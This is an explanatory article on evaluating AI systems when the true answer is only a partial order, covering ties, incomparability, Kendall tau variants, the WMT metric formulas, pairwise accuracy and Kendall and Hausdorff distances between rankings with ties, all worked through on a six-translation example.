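# Evaluating AI systems when the true answer is only a partial order

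## Ties, incomparable items and the kinds of order an evaluation can have

Much of AI evaluation consists of ranking models by strength, answers by quality and incidents by severity. But many of the qualities evaluators care about do not order every pair of items. Two translations of the same sentence may both be free of errors, or one model may write better code while another answers faster. Evaluators then have to decide what it means to agree with an order that leaves some pairs unranked, and their decision can change which system ranks first.

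Capability tiers, which group models by how dangerous their abilities are, are one target of this kind. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Two models that reach High but not Critical share a tier, and the tier doesn't show which is more capable. A model's tier can also be uncertain. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities for Astra, then an upcoming model. The European Union's code of practice also relies on tiers. AI companies must define them in advance and make them measurable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

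MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade the severity of harm that reported incidents have caused, in 13 categories and on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool with ten categories and did not claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) adds that the levels have an order but no known distances, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

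In a preference judgment, a person or a model compares two answers and judges which is better. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) sorts the outcomes into wins for the first model, wins for the second, and ties. It has no category for answers that are good in different ways. When a language model is the judge, the answer format also matters. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models received comparisons that determined the order of some pairs but not others. On the undetermined pairs, accuracy varied sharply between models when they answered in free form, and Claude-4.5-S did very badly. Every model was close to perfect when the answers were multiple-choice.

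### Total, weak and partial orders

In a total order of n items, one item ranks above the other in each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For example, translation A is better than B, B is better than C, and no two translations are tied.

A weak order, also called a bucket order or partial ranking, is a ranking with ties. Items are sorted into groups, and the groups are ranked. For example, A comes first, B and C tie for second, and D comes last. Capability tiers within a single area of risk form a weak order.

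In a partial order, "better than" only has to be consistent. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) gives the conditions: nothing is better than itself; if x is better than y, then y is not better than x; and if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Any number of pairs may be left unordered. Every total order is a weak order, and every weak order is a partial order.

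Some real grades show what a partial order looks like when it is not a weak one. Giudici and colleagues reproduce three incidents from the MIT tracker, with three of its thirty severity columns:

| People harmed | Physical harm (direct) | Malicious content (direct) | Privacy (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane passengers and crew | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse workers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Children | 1 | 3 | 1 |

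Suppose one incident is worse than another if its grade is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. Then the airplane incident is worse than the warehouse incident. The incident that harmed children has a higher grade than either for malicious content and a lower one for physical harm. Since the grades of different categories have no common scale, the higher grade can't offset the lower one, and this incident can't be ranked against either of the others.

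In a drawing of this order, called a Hasse diagram, the airplane incident sits above the warehouse incident and a line joins them. The children's incident stands off to one side. An imaginary fourth incident with a 1 in every column would go at the bottom, with one line up to the warehouse incident and another up to the children's incident. It would need no line to the airplane incident, because the path through the warehouse incident already implies that relation.

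No ranking with ties reproduces the drawing. Tying the children's incident with the airplane incident would make it worse than the warehouse incident, and tying it with the warehouse incident would make it less severe than the airplane incident. The grades support neither conclusion. Brandenburg and colleagues give the general test that in a weak order, whenever x ranks above y, any third item must rank below x or above y. The children's incident fails this test because the grades place it neither below the airplane incident nor above the warehouse incident.

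A linear extension is a complete ranking without ties that contradicts nothing in a given partial order. The four incidents have three linear extensions, because the imaginary incident always comes last, the airplane incident always precedes the warehouse incident, and the children's incident can go before, between or after those two. Every partial order has at least one linear extension, as *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mesinga Mwafise, 2024) notes, and often many. If we know only that item 1 precedes item 2 and item 3 precedes item 4, 6 of the 24 possible rankings of the four items remain. For a weak order, the number of linear extensions is easy to find by multiplying together the number of ways to arrange each group. For partial orders in general, counting them is very hard, and *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) puts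 the practical limit at about 40 items. Anyone who publishes a single complete ranking of partially ordered items has chosen one linear extension, usually without saying so.

### Why a pair may lack an order

A partial order shows that a pair has no order. It does not show why, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The items may be equal. Two translations without a single error are equally good if freedom from error is the quality at issue.

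Two items may be incomparable, which Li and colleagues describe as "not equal but actually having no order". This looks like equality, since neither item ranks above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a way to tell them apart, the small improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's example, a person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. Raz thinks it would not be, so the careers were not equal. Similarly, if the two incidents were equally severe, raising the privacy grade of the children's incident from 1 to 2 would make it worse than the warehouse incident. It does not, because the warehouse incident still has a higher grade for physical harm.

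Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some think that a full ranking exists but people don't know enough to see it. John Broome and others think the comparison is vague, so that one item is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang defends a fourth relation, parity. In her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and neither is more creative than the other, but they can still be compared. She imagines a series of ever worse sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and argues that no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. The encyclopedia therefore calls the wider class, which includes parity, "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation. An evaluator does not have to settle this, but the remedies differ. More investigation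 may resolve ignorance and a sharper definition of severity may resolve vagueness, but neither would help much with parity.

A missing ranking between two items may also mean only that nobody compared them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers A to the rest. That settles four of the ten pairs, and she has no reason to think about the other six. Some of those six may be ties, and in others she may have a clear preference that she would state if asked.

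Finally, the data may be too noisy to tell items apart. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) contrasts two readings of a tie in a ranking. On one reading, the tied items occupy the same rank, and it is an error for a metric to separate them. On the other, which is traditional in statistics, a strict order exists but the information about it has been lost, either because the scores agree to the last reported digit or because the measurements are too rough. In that case, it makes sense to break the tie in every possible way and average the results. Ties are common. In six years of web-search evaluations that Corsi and Urbano examined, an average of 26% of the retrieved documents shared a score with another document.

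Published methods do not always distinguish between these reasons. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) proposes a way to compare classifiers on several criteria at once that leaves a pair unordered when evidence or "conceptual rigour" is insufficient. This cautious policy is probably a good one, but a reader who sees the unordered pair cannot tell whether more data would help.

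### Equality carries over, closeness does not

Equality is transitive. If translations 1 and 2 are equally good, and so are 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 are equally good. The ties in a weak order therefore form groups that don't overlap.

Incomparability need not be transitive. For example, the airplane incident is incomparable to the children's incident, and the children's incident is incomparable to the warehouse incident, but the airplane incident is worse than the warehouse incident.

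"Too close to call" is not transitive either. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next. Yet a person who dislikes sweet coffee clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Utility theorists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, although critics had pointed out that people cannot detect every difference in utility. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) then examined intransitive indifference relations.

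Measurements behave much like coffee drinkers. Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi (2024), in *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data*, rank programs by their running times. They treat one program as better than another only if the middle half of its measured times lies entirely below the middle half of the other's. In a simulated example, programs W, X, Y and Z have average times of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.43. X varies six times as much as W or Y, so its range overlaps both of theirs, while W and Y do not overlap each other. Z is slower than all three. Sankaran and colleagues find three reasonable rankings here, each with Z last:

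- W, X and Y share first place, because a chain of overlaps connects them.
- W is first, and X and Y share second place.
- W and X share first place, and Y is second.

So the number of "best" programs is three, one or two, depending on the ranking. All three rankings meet Sankaran and colleagues' criteria: no item ranks above one that beats it, each pair of neighbouring groups contains at least one clear win, and a chain of overlaps links the members of every group. Ranking the same four programs by their median times would have produced an unambiguous total order, so the kind of order depends on the comparison rule as well as the data.

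With several criteria, treating close values as equal can even keep "better than" from being a partial order. In the encyclopedia's example, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red ball, box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue ball. In each comparison, the other two balls are close enough to count as equal. Each judgment is sensible, but together they form a cycle, which a partial order does not allow.

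### A six-item example

Machine translation offers a compact case in which the treatment of ties matters. Researchers in that field test automatic metrics by comparing the metrics' scores with human judgments, a procedure known as meta-evaluation. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, invented six translations with human scores h and two metrics, m1 and m2:

- h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]
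- m1 = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1]
- m2 = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

Take a higher number to mean a better translation; the pair counts come out the same the other way round. Six items make 15 pairs. The humans tie the first four translations with one another, which accounts for 6 pairs, and they order the other 9. Each pair then belongs to one of five classes:

| Class | Humans | Metric | m1 | m2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
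| Concordant (C) | order the pair | orders it the same way | 8 | 9 |
| Discordant (D) | order the pair | orders it the opposite way | 1 | 0 |
| Tied only by humans (Th) | tie | orders the pair | 0 | 6 |
| Tied only by the metric (Tm) | order the pair | ties | 0 | 0 |
| Tied by both (Thm) | tie | ties | 6 | 0 |

Metric m1 reproduces all six human ties and correctly places the first four translations below the last two. Its only error is swapping translations 5 and 6. Metric m2 gets all nine ordered pairs right but also ranks the four tied translations. Neither metric has a pair in Tm. A metric that gave translations 5 and 6 the same score would have one.

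The numbers are small, but the proportions are realistic. The humans tie 40% of the pairs here. In the 2022 data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, expert annotators' scores tied 53% of the pairs for English to German, 44% for English to Russian and 42% for Chinese to English. Both styles of metric also exist. Metric-X, which predicts a decimal score, tied fewer than 1% of the pairs for each language pair, and a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score tied between 47% and 70%.

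Which metric is better depends on what the human ties mean and what the metric is for. Deutsch and colleagues count one mistake for m1 and six for m2. This treats the human ties as real equality, and they argue that expert scores deserve that trust. If the ties are instead lost information, m2 doesn't contradict the humans at all, because its ranking is one of the 24 linear extensions of their scores, whereas m1 contradicts them once. The better choice for finding the single best translation is m2, which picks the humans' favourite, number 6, while m1 picks the runner-up. But a user who wants to know whether two translations differ in quality at all gets six false alarms from m2 and none from m1. The usual correlation measures also disagree about which metric is better.

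## Correlation measures built from pair counts

The usual correlation measures give conflicting results for m1 and m2 because they treat ties differently. All of them can be computed from the five pair counts in the six-item example: C (concordant), D (discordant), Th (tied only by the humans), Tm (tied only by the metric) and Thm (tied by both). Most divide C − D by some number of pairs, and the choice of divisor determines how heavily they penalize ties.

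In this table, n is the number of items, and k is the number of distinct scores on whichever side has fewer. The last column gives the result for a metric that reproduces the human scores exactly.

| Measure | Formula | m1 | m2 | Copy of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / (C + D + Th + Tm + Thm) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + Th)(C + D + Tm)) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
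| Tau-c | 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Somers' D, human scores independent | (C − D) / (C + D + Tm) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Somers' D, metric independent | (C − D) / (C + D + Th) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

### Kendall's tau-a, tau-b and tau-c

Maurice Kendall's original measure, tau-a, divides C − D by the total number of pairs. A tie adds one to the divisor and nothing to C − D, whether or not the tie is correct. So ranking the six pairs that m1 correctly ties doesn't lower m2's score. Metric m2 scores higher than m1, 9/15 to 7/15, only because m1 swapped translations 5 and 6. A perfect copy of the human scores would also get 9/15, because the humans order only nine pairs.

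Tau-b, which Kendall published in 1945, divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs the metric orders (C + D + Th) and the number the humans order (C + D + Tm). For m1, both numbers are 9. Metric m2 orders all 15 pairs, so its divisor is √(15 × 9), or about 11.6. The Th term therefore puts m1 back ahead of m2, but only by 0.003.

The square root in tau-b comes from the formula for an ordinary correlation. Each pair gets a label of +1 or −1 for the direction in which the humans order it, or 0 if they tie it. It gets a second label in the same way from the metric. The products of the two labels add up to C − D. The squares of the human labels add up to the number of pairs the humans order, and the squares of the metric labels add up to the number the metric orders. Dividing C − D by the square root of the product of these two counts gives tau-b. The *kendalltau* function in the Python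 library SciPy calculates tau-b unless the user asks for tau-c, so many published values of "Kendall's tau" are probably tau-b.

Tau-b can't reach 1 when the two sides have different numbers of distinct scores, as h and m2 do. Alan Stuart tried to fix this in 1953 with tau-c, which divides C − D by the largest value it could have if the items fell into k equal groups, n²(k − 1)/(2k). For six items in three groups, that is 12. But the human scores form groups of four, one and one, with only nine ordered pairs between them, so even a perfect copy of h gets 9/12, or 0.75, and m2 gets the same. The documentation for the R function *StuartTauC*, in DescTools, recommends tau-c when one variable has more values than the other, but that advice is doubtful when the groups are as uneven as these.

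Deutsch and colleagues count each pair once but omit the factor of 2 from the formula for tau-c, so the values they report, 0.29 for m1 and 0.38 for m2, are half what they should be. Stuart's definition, SciPy and DescTools all include the factor. SAS's statistical software manual, *The FREQ Procedure*, also omits it, but defines its two counts as twice the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, so its formula is equivalent to Stuart's. The error doesn't affect which metric ranks higher, but it keeps every value at or below 0.5.

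### Gamma and Somers' D

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out every pair that either side ties. Without Th in the divisor, m2 returns to a perfect 1.00.

Leaving out the ties has the same effect as splitting them between concordant and discordant in the same proportion as the other pairs, an interpretation that Agresti (1976) credits to Quade in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*. All nine of m2's untied pairs are concordant, so gamma in effect counts its six false distinctions as six more correct answers.

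Agresti also tested how much coarse scoring changes the measures. He took pairs of continuous variables with a known correlation, cut each variable into two to ten categories, and calculated the measures from the resulting tables. With a correlation of 0.5, Kendall's tau for the uncut variables is 0.333. Over 226 ways of cutting them, tau-b averaged 0.321, tau-c 0.302 and gamma 0.573. Tau-a fell to 0.166 when he split both variables at the median, and to 0.046 when he split both at the tenth percentile. He recommended tau-b but warned that it could be far too low when more than 85% of pairs are tied.

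Agresti's result is good evidence for tau-b if ties are lost information. He judged the measures against the order that existed before he divided the variables into categories, so every tie in his data hid a real difference. If two error-free translations really are equal, there is no hidden order to recover, and his experiment doesn't show which measure to use.

Somers' D depends on which variable is treated as independent, because it corrects only for ties on that variable. SciPy's *somersd* documentation defines it as tau-a between the two variables, divided by tau-a between the independent variable and itself. That divisor is the share of pairs not tied on the independent variable. In the example in the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Somers' D*, 1,159 of 4,560 pairs tie on income, the independent variable. Dividing by the other 3,401 pairs gives 0.14, whereas dividing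 by all 4,560 would give 0.11.

When the human scores are the independent variable, Somers' D uses only the pairs that humans order, and m2 scores higher than m1 (1.00 against 0.78). When the metric is the independent variable, it uses only the pairs that the metric orders, and m1 scores higher (0.78 against 0.60). Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two values, which is √(0.78 × 0.78) = 0.78 for m1 and √(1.00 × 0.60) ≈ 0.77 for m2. The two metrics therefore nearly tie on tau-b, even though Somers' D clearly favors m2 in one direction and m1 in the other.

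The weakness of the direction that favours m1 is that it doesn't penalise a metric for tying translations that the humans ranked differently. If a metric scores translation 6 above the other five and ties those five, it orders five pairs, all correctly, and gets 1.00, although it misses four of the nine differences that the humans found.

Significance tests don't help to choose between these measures. According to SAS, the tests of whether gamma, tau-b, tau-c or Somers' D is zero are identical. They show whether a metric is related to the human scores at all, which is rarely in doubt. The measures differ in how they rank metrics that are related to the human scores.

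### The translation workshop's variants

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has long run a yearly comparison of automatic metrics. From 2010 to 2020, its organisers used three variants of Kendall's tau, all of which leave out pairs that humans rated as tied. The variants differ only in how they treat Tm, the pairs that humans ranked but the metric scored as tied.

Neither m1 nor m2 has such a pair, but a third metric, m3 = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1], does. It is correct about every pair except translations 5 and 6, which it ties. Its counts are C = 8, D = 0, Th = 0, Tm = 1 and Thm = 6.

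| Variant | Formula | Years in use | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2010 | (C − D − Tm) / (C + D + Tm) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| WMT 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WMT 2014 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tm) | 2014–2016 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The 2010 variant counts a missed difference as if the metric had reversed the pair, so m3 does no better than m1. Macháček and Bojar (2013), in *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*, thought this too harsh because a metric that gives two translations the same score should lose less than one that strongly contradicts the human judgments. They left out the pairs that the metric ties, which makes the 2013 formula the same as gamma.

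A year later they changed it again. The 2013 rule had turned out to reward metrics for tying the hard cases, as Macháček and Bojar (2014), in *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*, explain. They put Tm back into the divisor but not into the numerator. The result is Somers' D with the human scores as the independent variable, although they do not use that name. (They also write that the workshops up to 2012 had counted *human* ties as discordant. Their own table of coefficients shows that it was the metric's ties, as their 2013 paper had explained.)

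The three rules differ in whether they reward guessing to break a tie. Suppose m3's developer breaks the tie between translations 5 and 6 at random. All three rules give 1.00 if the guess is right and 0.78 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.89. If the tie is left in place, m3 gets 0.78 under the 2010 rule, so guessing can only help, and 1.00 under the 2013 rule, so guessing can only hurt. The 2014 rule gives 0.89 for the tie, so guessing makes no difference on average.

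That neutrality is attractive, and *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) used the same rule in another field. It compared predicted rankings of student projects with rankings by teaching staff. A tie in the staff's ranking added no error, and a tie in the predicted ranking counted as half an error. Without the half, a predicted ranking with every project tied would have had no errors. If E is the number of errors divided by the number of pairs that the staff ordered, then 1 − 2E is the WMT 2014 formula.

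None of the three variants penalizes breaking human ties, however, so all three give m2 a perfect score. WMT switched to tau-b for 2021 and 2022.

### Pairwise accuracy with ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose counting correct ties as correct answers:

accuracy = (C + Thm) / (C + D + Th + Tm + Thm)

Metric m1 gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, or 0.93, and m2 gets 9 right, or 0.60. Metric m2 led on tau-a, which has the same divisor. The large reversal comes from including Thm in the numerator, which adds six pairs for m1 and none for m2.

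The accuracy can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1, like the taus. The rescaled score is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, (C + Thm − D − Th − Tm), divided by the number of all pairs, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1. On this scale m1 scores 0.87 and m2 scores 0.20. The two forms always rank metrics the same way. Deutsch and colleagues prefer the accuracy because people can read it directly as the share of pairs a metric got right.

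Pairwise accuracy treats a metric as a three-way classifier. For each pair of translations, human raters judge the first better, the second better, or the two tied. The metric's scores imply one of the same three answers, and accuracy is the share of pairs where the metric and the raters agree. The older measures treat a tied pair as having no answer.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Metric m3, which ties translations 5 and 6, has the same accuracy as m1, which reverses them. This is hard to defend when someone has to choose one of the two translations, because m1 would give them the worse one and m3 would leave the choice open. Weighted measures can penalize reversals more, and one of them, weighted kappa, is common for severity grades. In 2014 Macháček and Bojar considered a variant of this kind for translation, called HTIES. Its formula is (C + Thm − D) divided by the total number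 of pairs, so a reversal subtracts a point, while a missed or invented difference adds nothing. HTIES gives m3 0.93, m1 0.87 and m2 0.60.

Overall accuracy can also hide whether a metric's errors are on tied or ordered pairs, especially when most pairs are of one kind. Deutsch and colleagues therefore define precision and recall separately for ties and for ordered pairs. Precision is the share of the metric's answers of one kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the humans' answers of that kind that the metric reproduces.

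| Measure | Formula | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for ties | Thm / (Thm + Tm) | 1.00 | undefined | 0.86 |
| Recall for ties | Thm / (Thm + Th) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision for ordered pairs | C / (C + D + Th) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Recall for ordered pairs | C / (C + D + Tm) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

These four numbers describe m2 much better than 0.60 does, and they separate m1 from m3, whose accuracies are equal.

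The divisors in the last two rows are those of Somers' D. With the metric as the independent variable, Somers' D is the precision for ordered pairs minus the share of the metric's ordered pairs that are reversed. With the human scores as the independent variable, it is the recall for ordered pairs minus the share of the human scores' ordered pairs that are reversed. Much of the disagreement among the older measures therefore comes from the trade-off between precision and recall. Tau-b combines the two, while the WMT 2014 variant uses only recall.

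### When one side ties everything

A metric that gives all six translations the same score has no concordant or discordant pairs. Its counts are Tm = 9 and Thm = 6. For tau-b, the number of pairs that the metric orders is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. The same happens if the humans tie everything. Other measures fail in one case but not the other:

| Measure | Metric ties everything | Humans tie everything |
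|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0 | 0 |
| Tau-b, tau-c, gamma, WMT 2013 | undefined | undefined |
| Somers' D with human scores independent, WMT 2014 | 0 | undefined |
| Somers' D with metric independent | undefined | 0, or undefined if the metric also ties everything |
| WMT 2010 | −1 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | share of pairs that humans tie | share of pairs that the metric ties |

Like Kendall's measures, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations have this problem, since they are undefined for constant scores, as Deutsch and colleagues note. A correlation describes how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, and constant scores don't change.

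Undefined correlations are common because researchers usually calculate a separate correlation for the translations of each source sentence and then average the results. There may be only about 15 translations of a sentence, and if the sentence is easy, all of them may be free of errors. Researchers usually leave undefined values out of the average, but then two metrics' averages may cover different sentences, which a developer can exploit. Replacing undefined values with 0 is unfair in a different way. If the humans and the metric both tie all 15 translations, the metric is completely right but gets the score of a random guess, whereas pairwise accuracy gives it 1.00.

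### Whether human ties should count

The WMT organisers had reasons for leaving human ties out. In 2014, annotators ranked five translations at a time, and the organisers turned each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. Macháček and Bojar cite an experiment on synthetic speech suggesting that judging each pair separately would have given more stable results. WMT later used ratings from crowd workers and kept only pairs with a large difference in rating, because small differences were unreliable. In data like these, many ties probably hide real differences, and it would be a mistake to penalise m2 for breaking them.

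Macháček and Bojar also worried that HTIES would lead developers to tune their metrics to declare ties whenever a pair was hard. A metric that tied every pair would get a score equal to the share of human ties. They estimated that such a metric would have ranked among the best of 2013, even though it would provide no information.

Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose that for some pair of translations, there is a 40% chance that humans rate them as tied, a 35% chance that they prefer the first and a 25% chance that they prefer the second. Predicting a tie gives a metric the highest expected accuracy, 40% compared with 35% for predicting that the first is better. But that prediction omits the useful information that the first translation is more likely to be the better one. The incentive to predict a tie is stronger under HTIES, where a tie scores 0.40 on average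 and the best guess at an order scores 0.35 − 0.25, or 0.10.

Deutsch and colleagues reply that the way humans score translations has changed. Since 2020, expert translators have marked individual errors, and a translation's score is the sum of the weights of its errors. Most ties are now between translations in which the experts found no errors. In the 2022 English-to-German data, these pairs made up about three-quarters of the ties. Leaving ties out would discard most of the evidence on whether a metric can recognise that two translations are both good. The loss will probably grow as translation systems produce more error-free sentences.

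This reply is convincing for ties between error-free translations but weaker for the remaining ties, where two translations contain different errors whose weights add up to the same number. Some of those ties depend on the scoring formula. Another common formula divides the sum by the length of the translation, which lowers the share of tied pairs for English to Russian from 44% to 37%. Deutsch and colleagues found that their main conclusions still held with this formula.

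A stronger objection is that pairwise accuracy can favor a metric that ties everything. On the English to German data, when comparing translations of the same sentence, a constant metric scores 0.534, the share of pairs that humans tied. Metric-X, which almost never produces a tie, scores 0.325, although it is far better at ordering translations. Pairwise accuracy is therefore fair only between metrics that have had the same opportunity to produce ties, and Deutsch and colleagues use it with a tie threshold for each metric.

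## Distances between rankings with ties and partial orders

When a metric breaks a human tie, pairwise accuracy counts a full mistake and gamma counts nothing. Fagin and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Partial Rankings*, let the user set the cost instead. They start from the ordinary Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs that two complete rankings put in opposite orders. When the rankings contain ties, a reversed pair still costs 1, a pair that only one of the rankings ties costs p, and every other pair costs nothing. With the pair counts from the six-item example, the distance is

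K(p) = D + p(Th + Tm)

where p lies between 0 and 1. Lower is better, and a perfect copy of the human scores has a distance of 0.

The idea came from database search. Sorting a catalogue by a field with few distinct values leaves many items tied. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that existing methods for merging rankings handled these ties badly. Grades on a five-level scale cause the same problem.

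Metric m1 reverses one pair and reproduces every human tie, so its distance from h is 1. Metric m2 reverses no pairs but breaks six ties, so its distance is 6p. The two are equally far from h at p = 1/6, with m2 closer below that value and m1 closer above it. Metric m3, whose only error is to tie translations 5 and 6, has a distance of p, so it is closer to h than both unless p is 0 or 1.

### Choosing the penalty

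One way to narrow the choice is to require that K(p) be a metric in the mathematical sense. Such a distance is symmetric, is zero only between identical rankings, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one ranking to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

The triangle inequality fails if p is less than 1/2, even with only two items. Suppose one ranking puts x first, another puts y first, and a third ties them. The distance between the first two rankings is 1, while the distances through the tie add up to 2p. Fagin and colleagues proved that K(p) is a metric for every p from 1/2 to 1, as *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) recounts. For smaller positive values of p, they call K(p) a "near metric", and it always lies between 2p × K(1/2) and K(1/2). At p = 0 it is not a distance, because a ranking that ties everything would be at distance 0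 from every other ranking.

The crossover at 1/6 is outside the permitted range, so anyone who insists on a mathematical metric has to prefer m1. This is a weak reason, though, because an evaluator who only measures how far each translation metric is from one set of human scores doesn't need the triangle inequality. It matters for clustering rankings or merging many into one.

Published work uses both ends of the range. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), which compares rankings of strategies, sets p to 0.5, and *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) sets it to 1. Each choice gives a measure from the previous section in another form. K(1) is the number of pairs that a metric gets wrong, so for six items, 1 − K(1)/15 is pairwise accuracy. For the same six items, 1 − 2K(1/2)/15 is HTIES, the formula that Macháček and Bojar considered for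 the translation workshop.

A common justification for p = 1/2 is that breaking a tie at random gives the wrong order half the time. This works for pairs that only one ranking ties. But if both rankings tie a pair and both ties are broken at random, the results also conflict half the time, and K(1/2) adds nothing for such pairs. Averaged over all ways of breaking the ties, the Kendall distance is D + (Th + Tm + Thm)/2, which is 4 for m1 and 3 for m2, so the preference flips again. Corsi and Urbano point out that Kendall defined tau-a as this kind of average, which is why tau-a also favours m2.

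### Hausdorff and footrule distances

Another approach, the Hausdorff distance, compares two rankings through their linear extensions. Each linear extension of h has a distance to the closest linear extension of the metric's ranking, and the largest of these distances is the first result. Swapping the roles of the two rankings gives a second result. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two.

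Nobody has to list the extensions when the rankings are weak orders. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give the formula that Fagin and colleagues proved:

Hausdorff distance = D + max(Th, Tm)

The result is 1 for m1, because its ties can always be broken the same way as the human ones. For m2 it is 6, because one linear extension of h reverses m2's order of the first four translations.

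Checking every pair takes time proportional to n². Bansal and Fernández-Baca count the reversed pairs with a modified merge sort and get the ties from the sizes of the groups. For example, the human group of four contains six pairs, and Th is six minus the number of those pairs that the metric also ties. Their second algorithm takes time proportional to n log g, where g is the number of groups in whichever ranking has fewer. With five severity grades, this is close to linear in n.

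Spearman's footrule adds up how far each item moves between the two rankings, instead of counting pairs. Fagin and colleagues give each tied item the average of the positions its group occupies. Counting from the lowest score, the four tied translations in h all have position 2.5. Metric m2 puts them at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its footrule distance is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4. Metric m1 moves translations 5 and 6 by one position each, for a distance of 2. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) instead gives each tied item the lowest position in its group, which raises m2's distance to 6 and leaves m1's at 2.

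For complete rankings, Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance is at least the Kendall distance and at most twice as large. Fagin and colleagues extended the result to rankings with ties, showing that K(1/2), the footrule with average positions and the Hausdorff versions of both are all within constant factors of each other. For K(1/2) and the Kendall version of the Hausdorff distance, this follows because the larger of Th and Tm is between half their sum and their full sum.

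This is useful for designing algorithms, because a ranking that nearly minimises one of these distances can't be very far from minimising the others. But a factor of two is a lot when choosing between two metrics. For example, a fourth metric, m4 = [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2], wrongly scores translation 5 below the first four but makes no other mistake.

| Distance from h | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
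| Kendall, p = 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Kendall, Hausdorff | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Footrule, average positions | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Footrule, Hausdorff | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

With p = 1/2, metric m2 is closer to the human scores than m4 is. It is farther away than m4 under the Hausdorff version of the Kendall distance, and equally far under the Hausdorff version of the footrule. Under both Hausdorff distances, m1 and m3 are also equally far from the human scores, although m1 reverses translations 5 and 6 and m3 only ties them.

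Taking a maximum also hides which ranking has the extra ties. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) defines a one-sided Hausdorff distance and a symmetric version that averages the two directions. For weak orders, the one-sided distances are D + Th and D + Tm, and their average is K(1/2). This probably justifies the penalty of 1/2 better than random tie-breaking does.

### When unordered items are incomparable

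The Hausdorff distance also works for partial orders, because every partial order has linear extensions. Brandenburg and colleagues compare this worst-case measure with a best-case one, the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the smallest Kendall distance between any linear extension of one order and any linear extension of the other.

Suppose now that the four translations with a human score of 0 are incomparable rather than equally good, because each is good in a different way. In the human partial order, translation 6 is then above translation 5, both are above the other four, and those four are unordered. Metric m2's ranking is a linear extension of this partial order, so its nearest-neighbour distance is 0. Metric m1 still has a distance of 1, because it reverses translations 5 and 6. When the same human scores were taken to mean that the four translations were equally good, m2 was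 three to six times as far from them as m1, depending on the penalty.

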